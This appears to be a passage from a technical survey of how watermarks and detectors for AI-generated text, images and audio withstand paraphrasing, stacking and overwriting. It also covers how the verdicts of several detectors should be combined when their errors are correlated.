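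Tamim and Khan's own experiment is weaker evidence, although its main figure is more dramatic. Paraphrasing removed 98.3% of the SynthID-Text marks that their detector had found, and all of the KGW and Unigram marks. But the SynthID-Text detector had found the mark in only six of 30 unaltered texts, so the 59 paraphrases behind the 98.3% are all rewrites of those six. It probably missed the other 24 because its settings were wrong or the texts were too short. The experiment also used an open-source version of the watermark instead of Google's production system.

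*VOW* (2026), which proposes its own watermark, found that none of the schemes it evaluated stayed reliably detectable after paraphrasing, including by the recent model GPT-5.6 Luna. Repeated paraphrasing weakens detection further. In *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* (2023), one pass of DIPPER reduced detection of a red-green watermark from 99.8% to 80.7%, and five rounds of paraphrasing reduced it to below 20%, with a slight loss of quality.

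Anthropic concedes that a complete rewrite will remove Claude's watermark, but says it's arguable whether the text then still counts as AI-generated. That is fair when a person does the rewriting, but text rewritten by another model is plainly still AI-generated.

If the model used for paraphrasing is also watermarked, the paraphrase may carry the second provider's watermark instead of the first's. A fact-checker who queries only Claude's detector would find nothing, but the other provider's detector might recognise the text. Widespread watermarking therefore makes popular chatbots less useful for hiding that AI wrote a text. But a forger can avoid this by running a paraphraser such as DIPPER privately.

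Adding a second signal to the same words doesn't necessarily help. *WoE Wrote It?* (2026) describes a watermark for mixture-of-experts models, which route each token through a few of their many subnetworks. The detector replays this routing to find trigger positions, then counts the green tokens there. A paraphrase changes the tokens, which changes the routing, so it disturbs both the trigger positions and the green count. Detection fell to 34.9% on one model and 57.0% on another.

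### Passive detectors on rewritten text

Krishna, Song and colleagues (2023), in *Paraphrasing evades detectors of AI-generated text, but retrieval is an effective defense*, built the paraphrasing model DIPPER and used it to compare several layers. The table gives each layer's detection rate for 300-token answers by an early model, GPT2-XL, at a 1% false-alarm rate. The last two rows give results for two ways the provider can search a log of 3,000 outputs.

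| Layer | Original text | After the strongest paraphrase |
|---|---|---|
| Red-green watermark | 100% | 55.8% |
| DetectGPT, a passive detector | 74.9% | 7.6% |
| OpenAI's former text classifier, a passive detector | 59.2% | 32.7% |
| Log, comparing meaning | 100% | 87.7% |
| Log, comparing words | 100% | 97.8% |

Here the passive detectors would be a poor backup for the watermark. If the watermark and DetectGPT ran on the same paragraphs with these miss rates, 44.2% and 92.4%, between 36.6% and 44.2% of the paragraphs would escape both. Of every 100 paragraphs, DetectGPT would therefore catch at most about eight that the watermark missed.

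Paraphrasing raised the detection rate of one detector, RankGen, from 13.5% to 28.5% in a test on Wikipedia-style text. The rate rose because RankGen scores how well a passage continues its opening, and the paraphrases fitted less well. A layer that improves when others get worse is valuable in theory, but RankGen still missed more than 70% of the paraphrases.

In *Improving Detection of Watermarked Language Models*, Bahri and Wieting (2025) of Google DeepMind ran watermark and passive detectors on the same texts, separately and combined. They generated answers with Gemma-7B, gave each detector 100 tokens, and measured accuracy on an equal mix of generated and human answers, so guessing would score 50%.

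Before any attack, Aaronson's watermark alone was 90.4% accurate and a trained classifier, RoBERTa, was 86.0% accurate. A simple statistical model that weighed both scores reached 98.3%. The classifier helped most when prompts left few word choices for the watermark to influence. On the fifth of prompts that allowed the least variety, combining the two raised accuracy from 75% to over 95%.

Bahri and Wieting then had Gemini 1.5 Pro paraphrase the marked answers. The watermark detectors became nearly random, while the passive detectors alone were still around 70% to 80% accurate. Combining them added very little in most cases, because the watermark score now contained almost no information. The exception was RoBERTa, which still gained 8% when combined with Aaronson's watermark.

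The watermark withstood paraphrasing better than the passive detectors in Krishna and colleagues' test, but the passive detectors did better in Bahri and Wieting's. The experiments differed in text length, watermark, detectors and paraphraser, so they don't show which layer is more robust. The passive detectors probably did better in the second test partly because Gemini's paraphrases are also AI-generated and may contain traces that such detectors can pick up. Bahri and Wieting also tuned their detectors on texts that had undergone the same attack, which a checker facing an unknown paraphraser couldn't do.

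Random token replacement had nearly the opposite effect. It weakened the watermarks but completely defeated the passive detectors that measure how predictable a text is, because even one absurd word can make a whole passage look human-written. The watermarks and these detectors therefore have partly separate weaknesses, but this does little to stop a forger, who can paraphrase instead of using random replacement, which ruins the text.

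### Searching the provider's log

A log doesn't depend on a signal in the wording, so it could still work when a watermark is gone. Krishna and colleagues' design finds the stored output most similar to the suspect text and reports a match if the similarity exceeds a threshold, so the two texts don't have to be identical.

The researchers compared two ways of measuring similarity. One turns each text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The other, BM25, is a standard search-engine method that scores shared words and gives rare ones more weight. BM25 caught 97.8% of the strongest paraphrases of GPT2-XL's answers, compared with 87.7% for the meaning-based search. If those texts had also been watermarked, the two layers together would have missed at most 2.2%, and the log alone would have caught nearly all the paraphrases that were detected.

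BM25's success also means that the log isn't fully independent of the watermark. BM25 matches a paraphrase to the logged text partly by the words that survive, such as the name of the flooded station. Translation into another language would leave few words to match and would probably erase the watermark too. A meaning-based search that works across languages might do better, but Krishna and colleagues didn't test one.

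Larger databases make false matches more likely, so the provider has to require a closer match. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, a log of one million outputs caught 98.3% of paraphrases of book-like text and 90.0% of paraphrases of Wikipedia-like text. With 15 million outputs, those figures fell to 97.3% and 80.4%. Stored answers also become harder to tell apart as more users ask about the same topics.

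Text length matters less for a log than for a watermark. Detection was below 25% when the suspect text had 20 words, but it rose quickly with length and began to level off at around 50 words. A log could therefore cover passages shorter than 200 tokens, the length at which the European Code starts to require a watermark.

Krishna and colleagues estimated the storage and search time needed for ChatGPT in 2023, when it had about 2 billion visits a month. At 500 tokens per visit, a month's output would take five terabytes, which fits on a portable hard disk. Searching it would take about 130 seconds on a laptop processor, and far less on a provider's servers. The requirements would be larger now, but storage is unlikely to stop a company from keeping and searching its output.

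Privacy is a harder problem because each answer from the search service reveals something about other people's chats. Somebody could submit a guess about a private conversation and see whether it matches. Krishna and colleagues suggest limiting access to trusted users, returning only a yes or no, and restricting the number of queries.

The log loses deleted texts and covers only one provider's outputs, with none from models that people run on their own machines. It can also raise false alarms on famous passages. If a chatbot has recited the Gettysburg Address, a search of the log will flag Lincoln's words as machine-generated. Krishna and colleagues propose also searching the model's training data, since a text that appears in both places is probably a quotation.

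They paraphrased each text only once, so their figures don't measure how well a log withstands persistent attackers. Repeated rewriting should move a text further from the stored original, but it also tends to change the meaning, which limits how much rewriting an attacker can do. Evasion is easier for attackers who can query the log, because they can stop at the first version that escapes detection. This is a reason to restrict access to the log, as with watermark detectors.

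Anthropic lists only watermarks and Content Credentials as its marking techniques for Claude, so someone checking a heavily paraphrased passage can't fall back on a log search.

### Watermarks in the meaning of sentences

Another way to withstand paraphrasing is to put the watermark in meaning instead of words. SemStamp divides possible sentence meanings into marked and unmarked regions. The generator writes a sentence, checks which region it falls in, and tries again if the region is unmarked. The detector then counts the sentences in marked regions. A faithful paraphrase should usually stay in the same region as the original.

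A text has far fewer sentences than tokens, which limits the score a sentence-level watermark can reach. Suppose the flood paragraph has 15 sentences and half of the space is marked. Even if all 15 fall in marked regions, the score is only (15 − 7.5) / (√15 / 2), or 3.9. Marking a quarter of the space raises the highest possible score to 6.7, but the generator then needs about four attempts per sentence instead of two.

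Paraphrasers can also merge, split or reorder sentences, so that the detector compares the wrong units. *AliMark* (2026) addresses this by trying several ways of dividing and aligning a text and keeping the highest score. Its test attacks rightly include DIPPER and GPT-3.5, which restructure whole passages, unlike simpler paraphrasers that work sentence by sentence. Taking the highest of several scores also gives human text more chances to pass the threshold, so the threshold has to be higher.

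Semantic watermarks, like word-based ones, need some freedom in what the text can say. *Semantic Differentiation for Tackling Challenges in Watermarking Low-Entropy Constrained Generation Outputs* (2026) found that existing sentence-level methods such as SemStamp perform poorly on tasks like translation, even before an attack, because the source text largely fixes the meaning. Its own method handles these tasks by spreading similar sentences over different regions, but this could let a strong paraphraser move a sentence out of a marked region without changing its meaning much. Adding a semantic watermark to a word-based one may therefore help against paraphrasing, but not on tasks with little freedom, where both are weak.

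### Stacking watermarks in one text

Niess and Kern (2025), in *Ensemble Watermarks for Large Language Models*, report the most encouraging result for stacking in text. They combined a red-green watermark with an acrostic pattern in initial letters and a feature based on sensorimotor norms, which are ratings of how strongly words relate to the senses and bodily action. The ensemble detected 98% of texts before paraphrasing and 95% afterwards, while the red-green watermark alone detected 49% afterwards.

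If the ensemble caught everything that the red-green watermark caught, the two extra features caught about nine in ten of the texts that red-green missed. They would then complement it unusually well, perhaps because a paraphraser often replaces a word with one that has the same sensory character. But the ensemble also puts more signal into the text than red-green alone, so the comparison doesn't separate the benefit of diversity from that of a stronger watermark. A fairer test would give the single watermark the same total effect on the text. The result also depends on the paraphraser, since one that reorders sentences and changes their openings should do more damage to an acrostic.

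Wang and colleagues combined watermarks that act at different stages of word selection. A logit watermark changes the model's scores for candidate words before it picks one, as the red-green scheme does. A sampling watermark, such as Aaronson's, changes only the random draw. Their framework, SymMark, can combine the two in three ways:

- In series, both watermarks act on every token. This gives the strongest signal but may lower the quality of the text.
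- In parallel, the two watermarks take alternate tokens, which interferes less with the writing.
- The hybrid version decides at each token. It applies the logit watermark when the model is uncertain, and the sampling watermark when the leading candidates have similar meanings.

The parallel version lowers each watermark's z-score because z grows with the number of tokens scored. Each watermark gets only 150 of the flood paragraph's 300 tokens, so at 65% green a red-green component would score 3.7 instead of 5.2. If the detector judges each watermark separately, the pair could miss a text that either watermark would have caught if used alone.

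SymMark's detector flags a text if either component passes its threshold, so the two false-alarm rates can add up. In tests on unaltered passages of about 200 tokens, the series version caught every text with no false alarms, but Unigram alone caught 99% to 100%, which left almost nothing to gain. Wang and colleagues report that the series version also survives attacks best of the three. That may reflect its stronger total signal, because both components depend on the same sequence of words. A paraphraser works on the finished text, so it replaces both signals together regardless of the stage at which each watermark acts.

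### Why weaker rounds can work better

Adding signals to a text can backfire even when no one attacks the text, as Chen and colleagues showed for watermarks that use several rounds. They call each round a layer, although all the rounds belong to one watermark.

In the earlier choice between "overcast" and "grey", the first round's expected green share is 62.5%. Half the time, the key gives the two words different colours, and the green one's probability rises from 50% to 75%. The next round then starts from a less even choice, so its expected green share falls to 60.9%. After many rounds, one word is nearly certain and a further round adds almost nothing.

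Chen and colleagues proved that a distortion-free round can't increase the average freedom left for the next one. They also proved that, for SynthID-Text and two other schemes, the expected green share can't rise from one round to the next. A weak round still adds noise to the total score, so extra rounds can lower the detection rate. With a Mistral model and a false-alarm rate of 0.01%, SynthID-Text detected 85.5% of texts with 25 rounds and 83.2% with 30.

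Their remedy is to weaken each round so that later rounds have more freedom. They mix 80% of a round's watermarked probabilities with 20% of the probabilities it started from. With 30 rounds, this raised detection from 83.2% to 87.4% on Mistral and from 88.4% to 90.5% on Llama.

Better tuning makes the watermark easier to detect in intact text, which is useful for short passages, but it does little against paraphrasing. The weaker rounds raised SynthID-Text's detection rate only from 12.7% to 13.0% on rephrased text, and from 8.7% to 10.3% on DIPPER's paraphrases. All the rounds still share the same words, so paraphrasing can damage them together.

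### Mixing several providers' models

Watermarks from different companies can also cancel each other out when a user combines their models. *Linear Ensembles Wash Away Watermarks* studies text generated by averaging several models' probabilities for each next word. Each provider's secret key biases word choice independently of the others, so averaging weakens every bias. The paper proves that the resulting distribution comes close to the one without any watermark.

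A rough calculation shows why a few models are enough. Suppose one model's watermark raises the green share from 50% to 65%, and two other models don't favour that list. Averaging the three gives a green share of 55%, and the score for 300 tokens falls from 5.2 to 1.7. In experiments with six watermarking schemes, averaging three models brought scores below 2, down from between 5 and 300. Even with a false-alarm rate as high as 5%, detectors caught fewer than half of the texts. The averaged models also produced better writing than the best rival attack.

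Independent failures are desirable when several watermarks are applied at full strength to one text, but when several models produce a text together, independent keys let their watermark signals cancel. Three companies could each deploy a good watermark and still have no detectable mark on the combined text.

The method needs the models' word probabilities, and *Decoding the AI Pen* notes that commercial providers tend to withhold them. Someone who runs open models privately can get the probabilities, but can usually also switch off the watermark. The threat is therefore greatest where providers expose probabilities but control the watermark themselves.

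*Linear Ensembles Wash Away Watermarks* concludes that providers must either accept the weakness or coordinate their signals to an unprecedented degree. If they all favoured the same words, averaging would preserve the watermark. But a shared key would create another common cause of failure, because one leak would expose every provider's watermark.

A log might survive this attack better than a watermark, because the forger generally has to send the growing mixed text back to each model to continue it. Krishna and colleagues suggest storing prompts with outputs to catch people who generate a text in small pieces, and the same records could contain most of a mixed text. But storing what users type would make the privacy problem worse.

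## Several watermarks in one file

Pictures, videos and recordings have more room for a signal than text does, so two watermarks in one file don't have to use the same few choices. A file can also collect several watermarks without anybody planning it. For example, a generator marks the picture of the flooded station, an editing program adds its own watermark when somebody retouches it, and a newspaper adds a third to track its copies. Several watermarks can protect better than one only if they can coexist in the same file.

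### Eight watermarks in pairs

Petrov, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *On the Coexistence and Ensembling of Watermarks*, tested eight image watermarks in pairs, two classical and six based on neural networks. They embedded one watermark in each of 1,020 images and added a second on top, repeating this for every pair in both orders. They then measured how often each decoder recovered its whole message, which is stricter than counting correct bits because one wrong bit counts as a failure.

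They expected the second watermark to erase the first, but for many pairs it did little damage. The table gives some of their results. PSNR measures closeness to the original in decibels (higher is closer).

| First watermark | Second watermark | First message recovered: alone, then under the second | Second message recovered: alone, then on top of the first | PSNR with both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
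| TrustMark B | SSL | 96%, 94% | 94%, 98% | 38.4 |
| SSL | TrustMark B | 94%, 82% | 96%, 95% | 38.4 |
| TrustMark B | RivaGAN | 96%, 94% | 76%, 79% | 37.5 |
| SSL | HiDDeN | 94%, 36% | 15%, 16% | 32.0 |
| TrustMark Q | RoSteALS | 94%, 18% | 72%, 67% | 30.8 |
| TrustMark B | TrustMark B | 96%, 0% | 96%, 91% | 38.0 |

The watermark added last is hardly affected, and sometimes its decoder does better than it would if the picture had no other watermark. Adding it damages the earlier watermark, so order matters. Both messages survived in 93% of pictures when SSL was added after TrustMark B, but in only 78% when TrustMark B was added after SSL.

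RoSteALS did the most damage to the watermark it was combined with. It uses an autoencoder to convert a picture into an internal description, hides its message in that description, and then rebuilds the picture from it. Adding RoSteALS is therefore a mild form of regeneration, which probably explains why so little of the earlier watermark remains.

Petrov and colleagues suggest a geometric reason why the other pairs don't interfere with each other. A watermark that has to survive cropping and compression can only use patterns that such edits won't turn into one another. These patterns are a small fraction of all the small changes one could make to a picture, so two separately designed methods are unlikely to use the same ones.

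Every pair of watermarks reduced picture quality more than either watermark did alone. TrustMark B alone scores 41.3 decibels and SSL alone scores 42.1, but together they score 38.4. This is about the drop expected from two equally strong, unrelated changes, where adding the second lowers the score by 3 decibels. When Petrov and colleagues weakened this pair until the picture's quality matched the average of the two separate scores, both messages survived in only 46% of pictures. Much of the watermarks' ability to coexist therefore depends on accepting a larger change to the picture.

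Watermarks built into a generator vary too. *Learning to Watermark in the Latent Space of Generative Models* (2026) describes models that learn to produce watermarked pictures directly. Adding a second watermark reduced bit accuracy by less than one percentage point on average with one model, but with another, each post-hoc watermark reduced it by between 7 and 8 points.

### Longer messages or sturdier ones

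Two 100-bit watermarks can together hold 200 bits. A provider can use the extra space for a longer identifier or for error correction. Error correction trades capacity for robustness, and it helped some watermarks much more than others.

RoSteALS clearly benefited from being combined with SSL. On its own, it delivered a 100-bit message in 72% of undistorted pictures. Adding SSL and using some bits for error correction raised this to 87% and brought the pictures 2 decibels closer to the originals. TrustMark B, a stronger watermark, did worse when combined with a 100-bit version of SSL, delivering its message in 81% of pictures instead of 96%, although picture quality improved slightly. Error correction took up half of the 200 bits but could repair only 15 wrong ones.

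A provider with a good watermark may do better to shorten its message than to add a second watermark. Petrov and colleagues cut the message in TrustMark Q to 32 bits and used the remaining capacity for error correction. After their harshest set of distortions, the decoder recovered the message from 88% of pictures. When they spread a message of the same length over TrustMark Q and RivaGAN, at the same image quality, the figure was 29%.

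These ensembles are a poor test of redundancy, because they spread a single message over both watermarks. If an attack scrambles one of two 100-bit watermarks, about 50 of the 200 bits come out wrong, far more than the code can repair. For redundancy, each watermark has to carry a complete identifier that can be read without the other.

### Signpost watermarks

A second, publicly readable watermark can also help a checker find the first. The European Code suggests this kind of signal as one way to make detectors interoperable. In *Signpost Watermarking*, Agarwal, Asnani and Collomosse (2026) built a small watermark for this purpose. Its 32 bits could hold an entry number from a public list of watermarking methods, so a browser would read the number and run only the matching decoder.

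The signpost is added first and has to survive any watermark the provider adds on top. Agarwal and colleagues therefore trained the network by adding each of four existing watermarks over the signpost and penalising every bit it could no longer read. After ordinary distortions and with TrustMark-P on top, the network read 96% of the signpost's bits correctly, compared with 84% for a version trained without the other watermarks.

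The benefit depended on which watermarks were included in the training. When the researchers left out TrustMark-P and kept the other three, the figure under TrustMark-P was 82%, no better than without such training. A signpost may therefore need retraining when an important new watermark appears. Video looks easier. On undistorted clips, adding a second watermark lowered the first one's bit accuracy by no more than 2.5 points in any pairing they tested, including with a watermark that wasn't used in the training.

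Adding ZOETROPE, an earlier signpost that wasn't trained to coexist with other watermarks, on top of TrustMark-P cut TrustMark-P's bit accuracy from 99.6% to 72.3%, even on pictures that nobody had distorted or attacked. The new signpost left it at 98.8%. At 72%, a detector could probably still recognise a 100-bit watermark, but its identifier would be unreadable. A browser could then select the right decoder but couldn't find the manifest.

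ZOETROPE also lowered the new signpost's own accuracy from 99.8% to 87.1%. Agarwal and colleagues aren't worried by this because they expect nobody to deploy two signposts together. Providers could agree not to, but that wouldn't bind someone who wants to damage the signpost.

A signpost reduces the computation needed for checking, but it isn't a backup for the main watermark. If a browser can read the signpost in 95% of pictures and the main watermark in 90%, and the two fail independently, it can read both in only 85.5%. Trying the most common decoders when it can't read a signpost would recover some of the loss.

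### Watermarks with different weak points

*Made to Measure* (Li, Peng et al., 2026) tested stacks in which every watermark carries the same full identifier, so one surviving watermark is enough to recover it. The stacks used VINE, TrustMark and VideoSeal, which tend to fail under different operations. VINE withstands regeneration fairly well but fails when somebody crops, rotates or flips the image. TrustMark survives a moderate crop but is weak against regeneration. VideoSeal, designed for video, is the best of the three against geometric changes.

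A small experiment on 24 pictures helps explain the difference between VINE and TrustMark. The researchers replaced part of each watermarked picture with the original and tried to read the watermark from the rest. VINE's decoder worked perfectly with only a narrow ring around the border, and did no better than guessing without it. TrustMark's decoder needed the interior but not the ring. Cropping removes the border, so it removes VINE's watermark but may leave TrustMark's readable.

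Before any attack, the three watermarks barely interfered with each other. The researchers tested every pair and all three together, in every order, on 100 pictures. Average bit accuracy was 99.4%, compared with 99.9% when each watermark was used alone. VideoSeal was the most sensitive, losing about 4 points when it was added first, before the other two. Even then, each decoder matched at least 64 of its 100 bits in every picture. This test shows only that the watermarks don't ruin each other.

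To measure robustness, Li and colleagues wrote 7,321 requests like those a provider might make. Each lists the attacks that the marked pictures must survive and sets limits on false alarms, image quality and processing time. A solution satisfies a request only if the detector accepts at least 90% of the test pictures after every attack on the list. Their system, TAILOR, chooses which of the three watermarks to use, in what order and how strongly. The table gives the share of requests satisfied.

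| Attacks in the request | Best single watermark | All three | TAILOR's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary processing and re-encoding | 100% | 99.6% | 100% |
| Cropping, rotation and other geometric changes | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Regeneration and AI editing | 69.7% | 97.3% | 97.3% |
| Dedicated watermark removal | 73.7% | 77.7% | 85.4% |
| A broad mixture | 23.5% | 97.7% | 98.3% |

The second column shows the best of the three single watermarks for each request, with its strength tuned as carefully as TAILOR's, so the comparison is fair. For ordinary processing, combining watermarks gave no improvement. The combination did far better on the broad mixture, where a watermark has to survive both cropping and regeneration and no single one does well at both.

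Dedicated removal gave the weakest result. Every request in that group includes a regeneration attack designed to remove watermarks. At their standard strengths, TrustMark and VideoSeal satisfied none of these requests, while VINE satisfied 54%. Only VINE held up well, so adding the other two helped less. They also used up part of the quality allowance, which is one reason TAILOR did better by leaving some watermarks out.

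These percentages are shares of requests, so they can't be read as detection rates or multiplied like miss rates. At standard strength, VINE and TrustMark satisfied none of the broad requests and VideoSeal satisfied 2.7%. Multiplying the failure rates would predict 2.7% for the three together, but when the researchers could choose any combination at those same strengths, they satisfied 51.6%. The prediction is too low because a single successful attack fails a request, and each watermark was failing because of a different attack on the list. Li and colleagues don't report how many pictures all three watermarks failed on, so a conditional miss rate can't be calculated.

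They also applied the attacks one at a time, apart from a few fixed combinations such as cropping followed by JPEG compression. An attacker who regenerates a picture and then crops it might remove TrustMark with one step and VINE with the other. The results are therefore good evidence that a mixed stack covers a wider range of single operations, but weak evidence about attackers who combine them. TAILOR is also given the list of attacks in advance, which a real provider wouldn't have. In a retest on 100 new pictures with new identifiers, it still met all but 10 of the 7,130 requests it had met before, and all 10 failures involved the same attack, two rounds of regeneration in a row.

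### Whether two watermarks miss the same pictures

Petrov and colleagues distorted pictures that carried TrustMark B with SSL on top and recorded how often both messages survived. They also tested each watermark alone, so we can calculate how often both would survive if their failures were independent. Comparing the two rates gives a rough check for overlapping failures, which the study didn't set out to measure.

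| Random distortions | TrustMark B alone | SSL alone | Both survive, if independent | Both survive, measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light cropping, scaling and compression | 96.9% | 86.1% | 83.4% | 88.7% |
| Mild mixture of many edits | 85.2% | 58.0% | 49.4% | 61.1% |
| Harsh mixture of many edits | 79.4% | 47.9% | 38.0% | 48.6% |

Both messages survived together more often than the multiplication rule predicts. If each watermark's separate survival rate stays the same, more shared successes also mean more shared failures. Under the harsh mixture, TrustMark B alone misses 20.6% of pictures. If the two watermarks failed independently, both would miss only 10.7%. But if each kept its separate rate in the pair, the measured rate of joint survival implies that both would miss about 21%, so SSL would catch almost none of the pictures that TrustMark B misses.

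The failures probably overlapped less than the separate rates suggest, because SSL's decoder did slightly better on top of TrustMark B than on clean pictures. For the failures to be independent, though, SSL's rate under the harsh mixture would have had to rise from 47.9% to at least 61%, unless TrustMark B also improved. With SSL underneath, both messages survived in only 32.7% of pictures, less than independence predicts, because TrustMark B had already damaged SSL. Separating overlap from interference exactly would require each watermark's own rate inside the pair.

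Based on Eckhardt and Lee's reasoning, we would expect some overlap, because the random distortions are mild for some pictures, while others get a tight crop, strong compression and blur.

### Combining watermarks in recordings

*Multiplexing Neural Audio Watermarks* (2025) applies the same idea to audio. It combines several watermarks in one recording because single ones often fail under adversarial attacks and neural reconstruction, the audio counterpart of regeneration. It compares adding the watermarks one after another with adding them in parallel, and proposes two other methods that divide the recording among the watermarks. One needs no training and divides the sound by time and frequency, adapting to what listeners can hear. The other, MaskNet, trains a network to divide the sound by time.

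Dividing the recording between watermarks should reduce interference and limit the audible disturbance, since the watermarks don't overlap. But if two watermarks split a ten-second clip evenly, each has only five seconds of signal, and a short excerpt may contain too little of either. Dividing the recording also doesn't protect any watermark from a neural codec, which resynthesises the whole clip. The combination would help only if the codec happened to preserve the kind of signal that one of the watermarks uses. As with images, testing this would require measuring the share of recordings on which every watermark fails after the same codec has processed them.

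### Costs that grow with the stack

Each extra watermark gives the detector another chance to match by accident, so the provider has to raise the threshold. Li and colleagues check three watermarks and a combined score, which gives four chances. At a false-alarm rate of 0.01%, their formula raises the threshold from 69 matching bits to 71. If the detector also searches 133 possible crops for a watermark that has moved, the threshold rises to 75. A damaged watermark with 70 matching bits would therefore meet the threshold if it were the only one in the file, but not if it were part of the stack.

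The loss of image quality depends on how the provider builds the stack. Always applying all three watermarks gave an average quality of 39.0 decibels, compared with 41.1 for TAILOR on the same requests. TAILOR also beat the best single watermark by half a decibel on the requests both could satisfy. A single watermark sometimes has to be very strong to survive the one attack it handles badly, and two weaker watermarks can then degrade the image less in total.

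### When a new watermark damages an old one

The zero in the last row of the first table shows a more serious problem. In all of Petrov and colleagues' tests, adding the same watermark again with a new message completely destroyed the old message. Adding TrustMark B over TrustMark Q, another version of the same design, or Q over B, destroyed the first message just as completely.

Bulychev and colleagues studied adding a second watermark as a way to remove the first, testing six post-hoc watermarks as attacks on eight target watermarks. For post-hoc targets, a second copy of the same watermark was consistently the most damaging. Detection of StegaStamp, Pixel Seal and Video Seal fell to nearly zero at a false-alarm rate of 1%. RoSteALS and ZoDiac were the most resistant, and no overlay pushed their detection below 50%.

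Petrov and colleagues found that RoSteALS lost every message when a second RoSteALS watermark was added. That seems to contradict the finding above, but they counted complete messages, which are much easier to destroy, while Bulychev and colleagues counted detections.

In the widest test so far, Abud and colleagues applied each of the 26 post-hoc watermarks in their benchmark on top of each of its 32 watermarking methods. Some watermarks that hold up well against ordinary distortions, such as cropping and compression, were highly vulnerable to a second watermark. Robustness to ordinary distortions is therefore a poor guide to how well a watermark will survive another one.

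A second watermark of the same kind tends to do the most damage to the first, and the designs suggest why. Both write to the same features of the picture, and the decoder can return only one message, so it returns the newer one. A different method usually writes somewhere else, as VINE and TrustMark do with the border and the interior. SSL is a partial exception, because its decoder can look for either of two messages if they use different secret directions. Even so, the first SSL message never survived the second, so the limit of one message per decoder can't be the whole explanation.

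Putting watermarks in different locations doesn't help if a new watermark changes the whole picture. ZoDiac brought detection close to zero for Tree-Ring and Stable Signature, the two built-in watermarks that Bulychev and colleagues tested, while the other overlays had little effect on them. ZoDiac uses a diffusion model to produce a new version of the picture, so adding its watermark partly regenerates the picture, much as RoSteALS did in the earlier experiment. Such an overlay could plausibly make several stacked watermarks fail together. Adding a second copy of one watermark in the stack is less of a threat, since it tends to leave the others detectable.

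A stack of different watermark designs should be harder to overwrite than a single watermark. To overwrite two watermarks, an attacker would have to add a second watermark of each design, which makes four in total. If all four change the picture equally strongly and in unrelated ways, they leave it 6 decibels further from the original than one does. This is only an estimate, because Bulychev and colleagues overwrote single watermarks. Agarwal and colleagues leave attacks on doubly marked pictures to future work.

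Overwriting can also happen by accident. If somebody generates the image of the flooded station with one company's tool and later retouches it with another tool from the same company, the second tool may replace the first watermark with its own. A checker would still find a valid watermark, but its identifier would lead to the record of the retouching. The company can prevent this by looking for an existing watermark before adding a new one, and listing the earlier record in the new manifest. It can't do this for a watermark that only a competitor's detector can read.

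## How detector verdicts are combined and how their errors correlate

A checker who flags an item when any layer detects AI content catches the most AI-generated content, but also gets every layer's false alarms. The checker could instead flag an item only when all the layers detect AI content, or add up their weighted verdicts. The best rule depends on how much the layers' errors overlap, and false alarms can overlap more or less than misses do.

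### Any, all or a weighted sum

Suppose a university runs three passive detectors on 10,000 essays, of which 1,000 are AI-written. Each detector catches 80% of the AI-written essays and wrongly flags 1% of the 9,000 human-written ones.

If the errors are independent, all three detectors miss 0.2³, or 0.8%, of the AI-written essays, so the "any" rule catches 99.2%. It also wrongly flags 1 − 0.99³, or about 3%, of the human essays. The "all" rule catches only 0.8³, or 51.2%, of the AI-written essays, but wrongly flags one human essay in a million. If the errors coincide perfectly, the three detectors always give the same answer, so the choice of rule makes no difference.

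| Rule | Independent errors | Identical errors |
|---|---|---|
| Any detector fires | 992 caught, 267 wrongly flagged | 800 caught, 90 wrongly flagged |
| At least two fire | 896 caught, 3 wrongly flagged | 800 caught, 90 wrongly flagged |
| All three fire | 512 caught, almost none wrongly flagged | 800 caught, 90 wrongly flagged |

Overlapping errors can help as well as hurt. Under the "any" rule, overlapping misses mean fewer AI-written essays are caught, but overlapping false alarms mean fewer innocent students are accused. Under the "all" rule, both numbers rise.

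The third rule converts each detector's result into a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more likely that result is for an AI-written essay than for a human one. A flag has a ratio of 0.8 / 0.01 = 80, and no flag has a ratio of 0.2 / 0.99, or about 0.2. The checker multiplies the odds before testing, 1 to 9, by the three ratios (or, equivalently, adds the logarithms). One flag out of three gives a 27% chance that the essay is AI-written, and two flags give 99.3%.

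With three equally good detectors that answer only yes or no, combining likelihood ratios amounts to counting votes. It is more useful when the detectors differ in quality or return scores, because a strong score from a good detector then counts for more. The ratios have to be calibrated, meaning that they match each detector's real error rates on the kind of content in question.

Multiplying the ratios also assumes that the detectors' errors are independent. If the three detectors always agree, three flags are no more evidence than one, and the true odds that a flagged text is AI-written are 800 to 90, or about 9 to 1. Multiplying gives 57,000 to 1. A disciplinary panel that relied on the second figure would think a mistake almost impossible, even though about one flagged student in ten is innocent. When no detector flags a text, multiplying understates the chance that it is AI-written,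 giving 0.09% instead of the true 2.2%.

### The effective number of votes

Survey statisticians have a formula for this kind of redundancy, which they use when people in the same sample tend to give similar answers. For n detectors whose errors have an average pairwise correlation of ρ, the effective number of votes is

n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Averaging n independent measurements divides the variance of their error by n. If the errors have correlation ρ, averaging divides it only by n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ), the effective number of independent measurements. Five detectors with ρ = 0.6 are therefore worth 5 / 3.4, or about 1.5 independent ones. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) derives an upper limit of 1/ρ on n_eff, however many detectors are added. Here that limit is about 1.7. It is similar to the minimum that a beta factor sets on the joint miss rate.

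Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied the formula to language models acting as judges. Nine models from seven families labelled 1,000 pairs of sentences, and Kohli compared their labels with the majority view of 100 people. The average error correlation was 0.39, so the nine judges were equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas independent judges of the same quality would have been right 99.99% of the time. Better ways of combining the votes, even with access to the right answers, closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and the accuracy expected of independent judges.

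In *SynthAVE* (2026), a panel of 21 judge configurations provided about as much information as 2.6 independent votes. Errors correlated at 0.53 between judges from the same model family and at 0.34 between judges from different families. These judges weren't looking for AI-generated content, so their correlations can't be used as estimates for detectors, but they suggest that using detectors from different suppliers makes their errors somewhat more independent, though not greatly so.

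A single effective number can also mislead, because a set of detectors may have nearly independent false alarms and strongly correlated misses.

### Two text detectors on the same web pages

Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) found this in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, where they estimated that about 24% of web pages contained AI-generated or AI-edited text by August 2026. Their statistical model assumed that two detectors made independent errors, so they checked that assumption. One detector was an open version of Pangram, a classifier trained on labelled examples. The other, Binoculars, compares how predictable a text is to two language models. The detectors share neither training data nor architecture.

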